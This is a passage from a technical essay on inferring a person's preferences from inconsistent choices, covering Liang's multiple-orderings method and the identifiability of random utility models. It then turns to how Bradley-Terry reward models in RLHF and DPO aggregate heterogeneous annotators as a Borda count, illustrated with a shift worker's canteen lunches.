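The method's main weakness is that nobody observes the error rate. As a partial remedy, Liang proposes checking how much λ can vary without changing the answer. A wide range suggests that the orderings are clearly distinct and errors are rare. For the ten lunches, the answer is two orderings at any assumed error rate below 40%, which seems reassuring.

But this range can't determine the number of orderings. Liang uses it to work out what the error rate and differentiation would have to be if a given number were correct. In the milk data, each of the five answers has its own range of possible error rates, so choosing among them requires outside knowledge of how often shoppers make mistakes.

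Kopylov sets the threshold for each menu separately. Suppose a person repeatedly faces a menu of salad, pasta and burger and takes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. From a menu of burger and soup, they take the burger 90% of the time. If the analyst ignores anything chosen less than 20% of the time, two orderings are enough to explain the remaining choices, "salad, burger, soup, pasta" and "pasta, burger, soup, salad". With a threshold of 5%, two would no longer be enough. The analyst doesn't have to judge the evidence for a whole ordering, but still has to choose a threshold.

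### Errors that look like preferences, and preferences that look like errors

A bend in the trade-off graph doesn't prove that a person has two preferences. Suppose there are three dishes, and someone sees every menu of two or three of them equally often and picks at random. By the formulas in Liang's proofs, one ordering leaves 54% of these choices unexplained on average, and two orderings leave 8%. The figures for the simulated diners, who did have two preferences, are almost the same, at 53% and 7%. Elsewhere Liang gives a figure for random choice that implies the second ordering reduces the unexplained share by less than half as much, but that figure doesn't match the formulas.

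The bend appears because any ordering and its reverse together explain every possible choice from a two-dish menu. The ten lunches have the same problem, since two orderings can explain any choices from the worker's menus. An analyst should therefore compare the whole graph with one for random choices from the same menus, as with the Houtman–Maks index. A bend at two orderings is much stronger evidence of a second preference with ten dishes than with three.

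Systematic errors are harder to detect because they are consistent with one another. Suppose the canteen's evening screen lists the burger first, then pasta, then salad, and the tired worker taps the first available dish. This habit would produce the four evening choices in the record. The method would infer the ordering "burger, pasta, salad" whether or not the worker wanted those dishes. The theorem doesn't rule out this mistake, because it assumes that errors are rare, and here they would make up 40% of the lunches. Such biases generally make it harder to learn values from behaviour.

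An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a rare preference as error. If only one lunch in 25 falls on a late shift, a separate preference ordering for evenings can explain at most 4% of the record. An analyst who allows for 5% errors will discard that ordering, however regular the evening choices are. A longer record won't help, because the number of choices the ordering must explain grows with the record. Yet a rare preference can matter a great deal. Someone who eats differently on a few religious fast days each year may care more about those meals than about all the others.

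### People who vary their choices on purpose

We can estimate the error rate by asking people the same question several times and counting how often their answers change, if we assume that a changed answer is a mistake.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this assumption with 80 students, who chose between pairs of lotteries. In the first part, each question came up three times, with other questions in between, and the students didn't know it would return. In a later part, they answered the same question three times in a row and knew this in advance. Agranov and Ortoleva paid them for only one randomly selected round from these two parts, so the students could not collect winnings from both lotteries by varying their answers.

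When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, as did 71% when the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all the changes were on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. In an unpaid questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had changed answers when the repetitions came in a row said they did so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify.

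For some questions, students could pay about five cents to have a computer flip a coin between the two lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. In shorter follow-up experiments, half the participants varied their answers to a lottery question with ten times the stakes, 34% varied them for a choice between payments at different times, and 42% for a choice about dividing money between people.

A person may also mix between options on purpose, which is neither choice error nor switching between orderings. In one model that Agranov and Ortoleva discuss, a person has several utility functions and judges each lottery by the function that gives it the lowest value. If one lottery does badly on the first function and the other does badly on the second, the person can prefer a coin flip between them to either one. This person has a single, stable way of choosing, but under Liang's method they would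 look like someone who switches between two orderings.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* that most inconsistency has a simpler cause, which is noise in people's judgements of value. This noise makes choices less consistent when two options are nearly equally good. In their reanalysis of the 2015 experiment, this account explained the changes between distant repetitions well. Agranov and Ortoleva had found that differences in utility predicted little once they accounted for whether a question was "hard" or "easy", but those labels already captured most of the effect, because the hard questions had very small differences and the easy ones very large, with nothing in between.

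The new experiments included many pairs with intermediate differences. In the first, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used 20 lottery pairs to estimate each person's utility function, then tested its predictions on 37 other pairs. People chose less consistently when the two lotteries had closer estimated utilities. They were also more likely to choose a free randomising device then, but how they chose to randomise didn't match how often they picked each lottery in repeated choices. In another experiment, 221 people could pay for a coin flip. They did so only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never did.

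The two positions are partly compatible. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when offered a device for doing so. Their reanalysis concerns questions repeated far apart, so it doesn't explain why most students changed their answers within three consecutive questions that they knew were identical. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their case against changing tastes assumes tastes stay fixed during those three questions. For a record of lunches on different days, noisy judgement seems the more likely explanation, because the worker doesn't face the same menu several times in a row.

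However, Liang's method can mistake noise for a second preference when a person is nearly indifferent. Suppose the worker has only one ordering and likes pasta very slightly more than burgers. Over 100 lunches when offered both, the worker might take pasta 55 times and the burger 45 times. The 45 burgers are errors, but they all go in the same direction, so an ordering with the two dishes swapped explains them all. The method would infer a second preference unless its assumed error rate were very high. An assistant that made this mistake would do little harm, because the worker barely cares which dish they get. Liang suggests that the shape of the trade-off graph could also help to detect indifference, but doesn't develop a test.

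### Different tastes or difficult comparisons

Closeness in value can't fully explain inconsistent choices. In one of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions, students chose between 98 tokens for certain and 103 tokens for certain. The difference in expected value was about as small as in most of the hard questions, yet no student changed their answer. 103 is obviously more than 98, but two lotteries with four possible prizes each are hard to compare. People may therefore choose inconsistently because a comparison is difficult, even if one option is much better for them.

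*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) develops a test to separate this difficulty from differences in taste. In one experiment, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If everyone shared one utility scale and chose less consistently only when options were close together on it, KitKat should beat fruit snacks at least 84% of the time, because the gap between them would be the sum of the other two gaps. One explanation for the lower figure is that people find it hard to compare chocolate with fruit snacks.

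Differences in taste can produce the same figures without any difficulty or error. Si gives an example of a population in which everyone always follows their own ordering:

| Ordering, best first | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

KitKat ranks above M&M's for 58 + 23 + 3 = 84% of these people, and the other two figures also match.

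Some patterns fit only one of the explanations. Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time. A single person could choose this way if A and C were hard to compare. Differences in taste alone could not produce this pattern, because anyone who ranks C above A must also rank B above A or C above B. At most 20% of people do either, so at least 80% would choose A over C. Conversely, suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Three equal groups with the orderings "A, B, C", "B, C, A" and "C, A, B" would produce this cycle, but one person with a single ordering could not, however hard the comparisons were.

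Si's test checks whether the observed frequencies could be a weighted average of the choice frequencies of individuals who each have one utility scale and find all comparisons equally easy, after allowing for sampling error. In the snack experiment and in another where people judged which images looked more alike, differences in taste alone explained the departures from a single scale well. This explanation fitted more of the real data than difficulty alone did. It would also rule out more data generated at random, so its better fit wasn't simply due to greater flexibility.

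This is good evidence that an analyst who ignores differences in taste can mistake them for difficulty. The comparisons may still have been difficult, though, because many patterns fit both explanations. Like the Danish milk data, these results pool many people. Si also finds that, with only a few options, choices between pairs can't distinguish a mix of people who each choose consistently from a mix of people who are each somewhat inconsistent.

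The same reasoning could in principle apply to one person, with occasions in place of people. If the shift worker followed the midday ordering at 60% of lunches and its reverse at the other 40%, they would choose salad over pasta, pasta over the burger, and salad over the burger, each 60% of the time. A worker with a single ordering and noisy judgement should choose salad over the burger more often than that, because those two are further apart in the ordering. In the common logit model of noisy choice, the figure would be about 69%. Telling 60% from 69% reliably would take roughly 200 choices between salad and burger alone. Even then, a result of 60% could mean that the worker has only one ordering but finds salads and burgers hard to compare.

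## Can the preferences themselves be recovered, or only their number?

At best, Liang's method for counting orderings tells an assistant that the shift worker has two. To suggest a lunch, the assistant also needs to know what the two orderings are, but as we saw earlier, two different pairs explain all ten lunches:

| Pair | Orderings, best first |
|---|---|
| Pasta in the middle | "salad, pasta, burger" and "burger, pasta, salad" |
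| Salad in the middle | "pasta, salad, burger" and "burger, salad, pasta" |

No other pair of orderings works. From two-dish menus, the worker chose each dish over each of the others at least once, so the two orderings must disagree about every two dishes, which makes each the reverse of the other. Three dishes allow only three pairs of reversed orderings. The worker also chose a burger from the full menu, so one ordering must rank the burger first, which rules out the pair with the burger in the middle.

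The difference matters when the canteen runs out of burgers, because the second choice of a worker who came for one would be whichever of pasta or salad is in the middle.

The record is ambiguous because the worker never saw all three dishes at midday. One more lunch, with the full menu, could settle which pair is right. If the worker chose salad, only the pair with pasta in the middle would fit, because neither ordering in the other pair starts with salad. If the worker chose the burger again, both pairs would still fit.

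### Moving an option to the bottom

Observing more lunches would help in the shift worker's case, but not for most sets of orderings. Liang calls a set of orderings *identifiable* if it perfectly explains some record of choices that no other set of the same size or smaller perfectly explains. A single ordering is always identifiable. A pair is identifiable only if the best option in each ordering is the worst in the other. No set of three or more is identifiable. These results apply to records that list menus and choices but not contexts, and they hold even if the person never makes a mistake.

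Suppose salad is first in one ordering but isn't last in another. The proof moves salad to the bottom of the second ordering and changes nothing else. If the second ordering explained a choice of pasta or a burger before the move, it still does, because that dish still ranks above everything it ranked above before. If it explained a choice of salad, the first ordering now explains that choice, since it picks salad from every menu that includes it. The altered set of orderings therefore explains every choice the original set did, so no record of choices can fit the original set without also fitting the altered one.

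Suppose a colleague of the shift worker always likes burgers least, and ranks the dishes "salad, pasta, burger" at midday and "pasta, salad, burger" in the evening. The table shows the effect of making the alteration twice, first moving salad to the bottom of the evening ordering and then moving pasta to the bottom of the midday one. The last column counts the different choices that each pair of orderings could produce from the four menus of two or three dishes.

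| Midday ordering | Evening ordering | Possible choices |
|---|---|---|
| salad, pasta, burger | pasta, salad, burger | 6 |
| salad, pasta, burger | pasta, burger, salad | 7 |
| salad, burger, pasta | pasta, burger, salad | 8 |

All three pairs explain every choice the colleague will ever make. A method that penalises only the number of orderings cannot distinguish the true pair from the other two, so it might return the pair in the bottom row. An assistant that relied on that pair would offer a burger whenever the colleague's favourite had run out, although the colleague never wants one.

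Three orderings, A, B and C, always fail because each one's favourite dish would have to be last in the other two. The favourites of A and B would then both be last in C, so they would be the same dish. That dish would have to be first in B, as B's favourite, and last in B, as A's favourite, which is impossible.

An opposite pair of orderings can be recovered because each ordering's favourite is ranked last in the other. Suppose the burger is first in one ordering and last in the other. If the worker takes something else from a menu that includes a burger, the choice must have come from the ordering that ranks the burger last. Choices from enough menus of this kind reveal that whole ordering, and menus that include its favourite reveal the other one in the same way. With ten dishes, only about one pair of orderings in 90 meets this condition.

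### Recovering the possible choices

Liang proposes a more modest target, the *choice implications* of a set of orderings. These are all the pairs of a menu and an option that at least one of the orderings would pick from it. The table above counts them for the colleague.

Recovering them takes a different penalty. Instead of counting orderings, the analyst looks for the set P that minimises

l(P) + λε(D, P)

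where l(P) is the number of choice implications and ε(D, P) is the number of choices in the record D that no ordering in P explains. Each possible choice now has its own price, so the method attributes it to the person only if it turns up often enough, roughly 1/λ times. With a long record of the colleague's choices, all three pairs in the table explain everything, but the true pair has the fewest choice implications and wins.

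Liang proves that this method finds the right choice implications in a long enough record if the error rate p is below α(1 − p), where α is how often the rarest choice would occur if the person made no errors. The analyst sets λ to 1/(p̃n), where n is the number of choices and p̃ is between p and α(1 − p). Every genuine choice then occurs often enough to be worth including, but the errors do not, even taken together. The proof assumes that every choice the orderings imply eventually appears in the record. This assumption would fail for a worker who only ever saw the full menu in the evening.

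The condition gets harder to meet as the number of dishes grows. Ten dishes make 1,013 menus of two or more. If all the menus are equally common and two orderings are each active half the time, the rarest choice makes up about one in 2,000 observations, so the guarantee covers only people who err less than 0.05% of the time. The 0.05% limit is too pessimistic for most real records, because the proof allows for every error being the same wrong choice, while careless errors usually scatter over many menus.

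Choice implications help an assistant by showing which dishes could be the worker's favourite on a given menu. But they don't always show which choices come from the same preference, and neither do exact choice frequencies.

### What frequencies add

Liang's result about identifiable sets doesn't use information about how often each choice occurs, but *random utility models* do. In these models, each choice comes from a preference ordering drawn at random, with probabilities that don't depend on the menu. Theorists ask what an analyst could learn from knowing exactly how often a person, or a population, picks each option from each menu.

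With three options, choice frequencies are enough to recover the share of each preference ordering. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) gives a formula that follows from earlier work. The share of the ranking "salad, pasta, burger" is the frequency of choosing pasta when the menu is pasta and burger, minus the frequency of choosing it from the full menu. This difference is the share of occasions on which adding salad would change the choice from pasta to salad.

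Suppose the shift worker follows the midday ordering at 60% of lunches and its reverse at the rest, regardless of the menu. They choose pasta over a burger 60% of the time but never choose it from the full menu, so the formula correctly gives 60%. If the orderings were instead "pasta, salad, burger" 60% of the time and "burger, salad, pasta" 40%, pasta would win 60% of the time on both menus, and the formula would give zero. A long record of frequencies can therefore distinguish the two pairs of orderings, but the ten lunches include only one choice from the full menu.

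With four or more options, the preferences may not be recoverable even from perfect choice frequencies. Caradonna and Turansick (2026) illustrate this in *Identification in Stochastic Choice* with voters who rank four transport policies. In the two electorates below, adapted from their example, everyone ranks rail and buses above congestion charges and bike lanes.

| | Half of the voters | The other half |
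|---|---|---|
| Electorate A | rail, buses, charges, bikes | buses, rail, bikes, charges |
| Electorate B | rail, buses, bikes, charges | buses, rail, charges, bikes |

Every possible poll gives the same totals in both electorates. Rail and buses split the vote equally if both are on the ballot, and either one gets every vote if it appears without the other. A poll on congestion charges against bike lanes is a tie. The electorates differ only in whether the people who favour rail also favour congestion charges, and the totals don't show that.

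The two electorates also can't be told apart by the choices they imply. The assistant had the same problem with the ten lunches, where it couldn't tell whether the worker who wants a burger prefers pasta or salad as a substitute.

Caradonna and Turansick prove that any two distributions of preference orderings that produce the same choice frequencies differ only by a series of swaps. Each swap takes two orderings that have the same set of options at the top, though possibly in a different order, and exchanges their rankings of the remaining options. Equal shares of the two new orderings produce the same choice frequencies as equal shares of the two original ones.

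The resulting uncertainty can be large. In their example, 37.5% of voters have the ordering "rail, buses, bikes, charges", and the rest have one of the other three orderings in the table. An analyst with perfect polling data who knew that no other orderings existed could conclude only that the share with that ordering was between 25% and 62.5%.

The problem grows quickly with the number of options. Sher and colleagues count 5,040 possible orderings of seven options, but only 441 choice frequencies from which to work out the share of each ordering. Some facts can still be recovered, such as how often each option ranks first, second or third. In both electorates, for example, half the voters rank bike lanes third. The frequencies also show what share of people would be better off with one menu than with another, which is often what a planner wants to know.

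### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

A learner can recover more if it restricts the possible orderings in advance. The simplest restriction is to allow only two, as Manzini and Mariotti (2016) do in *Dual Random Utility Maximisation*. For example, a shopper may use one ordering when in a hurry and another otherwise, and the shop's records don't show which one applied. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choice frequencies determine both orderings uniquely if the two have fixed and unequal probabilities.

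Unequal probabilities make it possible to tell which choices come from the same preference. If 60% of voters rank the options "rail, buses, charges, bikes" and 40% rank them "buses, rail, bikes, charges", then rail and charges each win their polls by 60 to 40, so they must have the same supporters. With an equal split, as in electorates A and B, every contested poll is a tie, so the percentages can't be used to match choices in this way. Near ties are little better in practice, because telling 52% from 48% reliably would take roughly 2,500 observations.

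The conclusion also depends on there really being only two orderings. Three orderings can produce the same 60–40 results:

- 20% rail, buses, charges, bikes
- 40% rail, buses, bikes, charges
- 40% buses, rail, charges, bikes

In this electorate, most people who favour rail prefer bike lanes to congestion charges. Choosing the explanation with two orderings is reasonable if a small number of orderings is more likely than a large number, but the frequencies don't support it over the explanation with three.

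Other restrictions limit which orderings are possible instead of how many there are. Chambers and Turansick (2024), in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice*, show that as the number of options grows, the share of all orderings that a uniquely identified model can allow falls rapidly towards zero. With many options, a researcher who wants unique identification must therefore rule out nearly every ordering before looking at any data.

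The preferences can sometimes be recovered when the options have a known structure. Suppose the options are lotteries and every ordering ranks them by their probability-weighted average utility, as expected utility theory requires. Choice frequencies then determine the distribution of orderings uniquely. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) extends this result to people who also dislike disappointment to varying degrees. But under *weighted expected utility*, which also gives prizes their own weights, uniqueness holds with three possible prizes and fails with four or more. How restrictive a model looks is therefore a poor guide to whether the preferences can be recovered, and a designer who relaxes an assumption to make a model more realistic may lose uniqueness without noticing.

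### When every self has a say

In all of these models, each choice follows a single ordering. A person's motives might instead all influence every choice. In *multi-self models*, a rule combines the utility functions of several "selves" into one decision.

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, find that these models are typically untestable unless the researcher limits the number of selves, even if the researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine. In a working-paper version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), they show that under one further assumption about how the preferences combine, at most five selves are generally needed to explain the choices for each "mistake" they contain.

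A good fit is therefore no evidence that the selves exist, just as it is no evidence for multiple orderings when N − 1 of them can explain any single-valued choices from N options. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers should collect reliable information about the number of selves. This is feasible for a household, where researchers can count the people who do the shopping, but it is much less clear what they would count for one person's motives.

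### Putting the context back

Recovering the preferences is much easier if the record includes the context of each choice and each context always activates the same ordering, though several contexts may share one. In one of Liang's examples, the contexts are four groups of people, men and women above and below the age of 65, and only age affects their preferences. The analyst doesn't know this in advance. The method assigns an ordering to each context, with the same trade-off as before between the number of orderings and the number of unexplained choices. With enough data, it shows that there are two orderings and which groups share each one.

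For the shift worker, adding the hour of each choice to the data is enough to recover both preferences. If the worker made no mistakes, the midday choices fit only the ranking "salad, pasta, burger" and the evening choices fit only its reverse, which rules out the pair of rankings with salad in the middle.

Labels also rule out the alteration that made three or more orderings unidentifiable. Without labels, the analyst could move salad to the bottom of the evening ordering and still explain every choice, because the midday ordering could explain any choice of salad. If a label shows that salad was chosen in the evening, the evening ordering has to explain that choice.

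Liang proves that, given enough data, the method recovers the exact ordering for every context if the error rate p is below α(1 − p)/2. Here α is how often the rarest combination of choice, menu and context would occur without errors. If that combination made up 10% of the record, the error rate would have to be below about 4.8%. The limit is half as high as the one for choice implications because the evidence for a separate ordering must outweigh any errors that point the other way and the penalty for the extra ordering together.

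Rare contexts therefore remain a problem for this method. If one lunch in 25 falls on a late shift, the guarantee requires an error rate below 2%. A learner with a long record could instead fit an ordering to each context separately. Success then depends on how often the person errs within each context rather than on how rare the context is. With a short record, a learner that fits each context separately tends to mistake errors for preferences, so it makes sense to share orderings between contexts at first and separate them as evidence accumulates.

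The labels also have to be the relevant ones. If the assistant recorded the day of the week and the late shifts rotated, every weekday would mix midday and evening choices. No weekday would have a single ordering, so Liang's guarantee would not apply.

### Frames and financial domains

Liang's 2016 version of the model builds on work by the economists Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant, who describe a choice problem as a menu and a *frame*, a circumstance of the choice other than the options. In Liang's version, the frame determines which ordering the person uses, and the analyst sees the menu but not the frame. The worker's missing hours are an example of a hidden frame.

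If the menu never changes, knowing how the options were framed is not enough to recover all of a person's preferences. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) models each option as having a basic utility, plus an additional amount when it is framed, for example by being highlighted on a screen. When all the options are always available, choices reveal which option is the favourite without any framing, which options beat that favourite once framed, and how those options rank against one another when framed. Choices do not determine the rest of the ranking. If a canteen always served all three dishes and varied only the highlighting, an assistant might learn that the worker's favourite is salad and that a highlighted burger beats it, but it would not learn whether the worker prefers pasta or burgers when neither is highlighted.

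Analysts usually know what kind of financial decision a person is making, so each decision already has a label. Liang cites a 2012 study by Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues in which just over 30% of people made choices across six financial domains that fitted a single attitude to risk.

This is evidence that preferences inferred in one part of a person's life may not carry over to another. It doesn't show how many preferences the people who fail the test have. Liang gives the example of someone with one attitude to risk for every kind of insurance and another for retirement savings. That person would fail with only two preferences. What people know about their options may also differ between domains, so some of the inconsistency could come from beliefs instead of attitudes to risk. And the 30% who pass may still have several preferences that happened not to conflict in the choices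 they faced.

### What a value learner should collect

The easiest improvement is to record the circumstances of each choice as it happens, such as the time, the place, who else was present and how the options were displayed. An assistant can merge contexts later if they turn out to share an ordering, but it can't easily reconstruct details it never recorded. However, each added label divides the record into smaller groups and makes the rarest combination of choice, menu and context even rarer. The assistant should therefore store many details but be slow to give each its own preference ordering.

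Several choices made under the same ordering are more informative than the same number made separately. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) finds that data on joint choices across menus can improve identification. Sher and colleagues name panel data, which follow the same consumers from menu to menu, as one way to identify the distribution fully. If a pollster asked each voter to choose both between rail and buses and between charges and bike lanes, the answers would distinguish electorate A from electorate B.

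Following one person over time does not achieve this if their ordering changes between choices. The learner needs two answers while the same ordering is active, and the easiest way to get them is to ask for a second choice. When the shift worker orders a burger from the full menu, the assistant could ask what they would like if the burgers had run out. Answering "pasta" would rule out the pair of orderings with salad in the middle, even if the assistant never learns the hour.

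An assistant that influences which options people see can also choose menus that reveal more about their preferences. For the shift worker, the most useful is the full menu at midday, while another evening offer of pasta or a burger would add little. After that, occasionally leaving out the usual favourite helps, because what the worker chooses instead shows which dish comes next in the ordering. An assistant that offers only the dish it expects the worker to want will never observe these choices.

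## What do reward-learning methods recover from the same choices?

Most AI systems that learn from people's choices fit a single utility function, usually called a *reward function*, and treat choices that depart from it as noise. *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2004) describes an early version of this approach. Earlier methods assumed that some utility function could explain everything a person did. When none could, these methods might find only a trivial function, such as one that values all outcomes equally. Nielsen and Jensen instead interpreted inconsistent behaviour as random deviations from one true utility function.

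They proposed one algorithm that learns from a whole batch of observations and another that keeps adapting, for people whose preferences change over time. In their tests, both approached the true function after very few observations. The adaptive version suits a person whose tastes drift, but the shift worker's tastes alternate. A learner that adapts slowly would blend the midday and evening tastes, and one that adapts quickly would predict a burger at midday after a lunch on a late shift.

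Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) brought this work into the early literature on AI value learning. It credited Nielsen and Jensen with the first practical algorithms for learning utilities from inconsistent behaviour. The basic idea dates back to at least 1984, when *Inferring Preferences in Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis Using a Logistic Regression Model* fitted a model of noisy choice to decision makers who contradicted themselves. That model is close to the one most developers use today.

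Muehlhauser and Helm also suggested another source of the inconsistency, which is that different systems in the brain may control different choices. The brain seems to have several valuation systems, including a habitual one that repeats whatever worked before and a deliberate one that considers consequences. If the habitual system sometimes determines the choice, researchers might use neuroscience to predict when it does, and recover the utility function of the deliberate system alone. The evening burgers would then have a systematic cause but would still count as errors. This was a proposal for research, and a record of meals doesn't show which system produced each choice. LessWrong's wiki entry *Utility extraction* presents both ideas.

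Another early proposal, by Daniel Dewey in 2011, gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, as LessWrong's *Value learning* describes. The probabilities express doubt about which function is correct, rather than several preferences the person holds at once. The agent could represent the shift worker only if the pool included a function that values dishes differently at different hours.

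### From perfect planning to noisy choice

*Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates a reward function from the behaviour of someone who makes a sequence of decisions. In the classical version, the learner knows how each action changes the situation and assumes that the person acts optimally. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, writes the problem in terms of an unknown cost for each state the person can be in. The costs must satisfy

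(P* − Pᵤ)(I − ρP*)⁻¹c ≤ 0 for every action u

where c lists the costs, P* holds the probabilities of moving between states under the person's own behaviour, Pᵤ holds those probabilities if the person takes action u, I is the identity matrix, and ρ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less. The product (I − ρP*)⁻¹c is the total future cost from each state if the person carries on as usual. The inequality therefore requires that no single departure from the person's usual behaviour would lower their expected future cost.

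Unlike Afriat's inequalities, these have a solution even when the choices are inconsistent, because giving every state the same reward satisfies them. If we likewise treat all ten lunch choices as optimal, salad must be at least as good as pasta and pasta at least as good as salad, and the same holds for the other pairs, so the only solution is that the worker likes all the lunches equally.

To avoid this, later methods allow for mistakes. The most common assumption is the *Boltzmann choice rule*, under which a person chooses option x from menu M with probability

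P(x | M) = exp(βu(x)) / Σ exp(βu(y))

where the sum covers every option y on the menu. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what they like best. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. For sequences of decisions, u(x) stands for the long-run value of an action. Choices alone can't separate β from u, since doubling one and halving the other changes nothing, so analysts usually set β to 1.

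With two options, the rule becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

r(x) is the reward, or score, of option x. When two options have equal rewards, the person chooses each with a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 between the rewards raises the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, state the assumption behind the formula, which is that the person has a fixed utility for each option, adds a new random disturbance to each utility every time they choose, and takes the option with the higher total.

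This model measures the strength of a preference by how consistently a person chooses one option over another, so it can overstate small differences in value. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, no student ever switched between 98 and 103 tokens, so the model would assign the two options very different values, although they differed by only five tokens.

### One set of scores for the lunches

The Bradley–Terry model covers only choices between two options, so we first leave out the evening when the person chose the burger from the full menu. In the nine lunches, each pair of dishes came up three times. The person chose salad over pasta twice, pasta over the burger twice, and salad over the burger twice. The scores that make these choices most probable are about 0.47 for salad, 0 for pasta and −0.47 for the burger.

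The model therefore predicts that the worker will choose salad over a burger about 72% of the time at any hour, but the worker always chooses the salad at midday and the burger in the evening.

| Method | What it recovers from the nine lunches | Salad over burger at midday | In the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest consistent subset | "salad, pasta, burger", with three errors | always | always |
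| Bradley–Terry | scores of 0.47, 0 and −0.47 | 72% | 72% |
| Two orderings, hours unknown | an ordering and its reverse, with no errors | either | either |
| Two orderings, hours known | one ordering for each hour, with no errors | always | never |

Bradley–Terry ranks the dishes in the same order as the largest consistent subset. It also gives probabilities, which are useful because an assistant that expects salad 72% of the time still allows for a burger. But the model fits the nine choices poorly, making them only about 1.6 times as probable as coin flips would. A hundred times as many lunches in the same proportions would give the same scores and only make the assistant more certain of them.

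The fit is poor partly because a person with one ordering and noisy judgement should choose salad more often against the burger than against pasta, but the worker chose it two-thirds of the time against both. As a compromise, the fitted scores predict salad over pasta and pasta over the burger too rarely, at 62% each, and salad over the burger too often.

With the tenth lunch added, the best scores under the Boltzmann rule put pasta and the burger level, with salad 0.39 above both. The predicted chance of salad over a burger falls from 72% to 60%. Pasta scored higher than the burger before this one evening choice was added, even though the worker's preferences at each hour are stable.

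If the assistant knows the hour, it can fit separate scores for midday and evening. But because all the midday choices agree, larger gaps between the scores always fit better, and the best-fitting scores grow without limit. Analysts usually add a penalty for large scores, which keeps them finite and leaves some probability that the person chooses by mistake.

### Pooled feedback and the Borda count

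Developers of language models face a similar problem, except that preferences differ between people instead of between hours. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses to a prompt. Developers fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to all the comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Both methods assume that one reward function describes all the annotators.

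Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that when annotators differ, the method ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the alternatives. They considered any "hidden context" that affects the answers but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator is or, in the worker's case, the hour. In the nine lunches, salad won four of its six comparisons, pasta three and the burger two, which is also the order of their Bradley–Terry scores.

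Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, restate this result for DPO and compare the Borda ranking with the one they think developers should want, which ranks responses by their average reward across types of user. The two can differ. In one of their examples, two types are equally common and give three responses these rewards:

| Response | Type A | Type B | Average |
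|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average. It also has the highest Borda count if response 3 makes up 2% of the alternatives in the data and the other two are equally common. If response 3 makes up 4%, response 1 comes first. Responses 1 and 2 each beat the other about half the time, but response 1 beats response 3 slightly more often than response 2 does, so a larger share of response 3 favors response 1. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the ranking depends on which pairs the developers choose to show.

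To see how often this matters, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each political group's rewards from its answers, then calculated the Borda ranking for different mixtures of alternatives. Some mixture changed the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. In half of the cases where the ranking could change, moving less than 23% of the sampling weight between options was enough to change it. The rewards come from a model of choice rather than actual comparisons, so these figures are only a rough guide to real feedback data.

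The Borda count can also favour compromises. Suppose one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest mildly prefer medium ones. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO ranks medium first, although long and short summaries have higher average rewards. In their example, the medium summary wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons with either of the others, but the ranking doesn't show how small that margin is.

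Both problems also apply to one person, because the result depends only on the overall frequency of each choice. If types A and B were one worker's midday and evening tastes, serving the third dish slightly more often in the canteen could change which dish the assistant ranked first.

### What annotator information buys

Nobody can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons without further assumptions. Suppose a worker values salad above a burger by 3 points on the Bradley–Terry scale at 60% of lunches, and values the burger above salad by 6 points at the other 40%. The worker values the burger more by an average of 0.6 points, but chooses salad about 57% of the time. A second worker who always values salad above the burger by 0.29 points also chooses it about 57% of the time. Their records look the same, even though the first worker favours the burger on average and the second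 favours salad. Shirali and colleagues prove that this impossibility holds for any continuous model of choice with at least two user types.

A small amount of information about annotators helps. It is enough to know that two answers came from the same person. Let m be the average gap in reward between two responses, and V the variance of that gap across people. The share who prefer the first response is then approximately

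σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Standard DPO drops the second term, which is harmless only when people mostly agree. Anonymous data can't supply V, but pairs of answers can. If people vary a lot, someone who picks the first response once is especially likely to pick it again, and the learner can estimate V from this excess. In a small simulation with three types of user, standard DPO favoured responses with a lower average reward than the best ones available, and the correction moved it towards the best ones.

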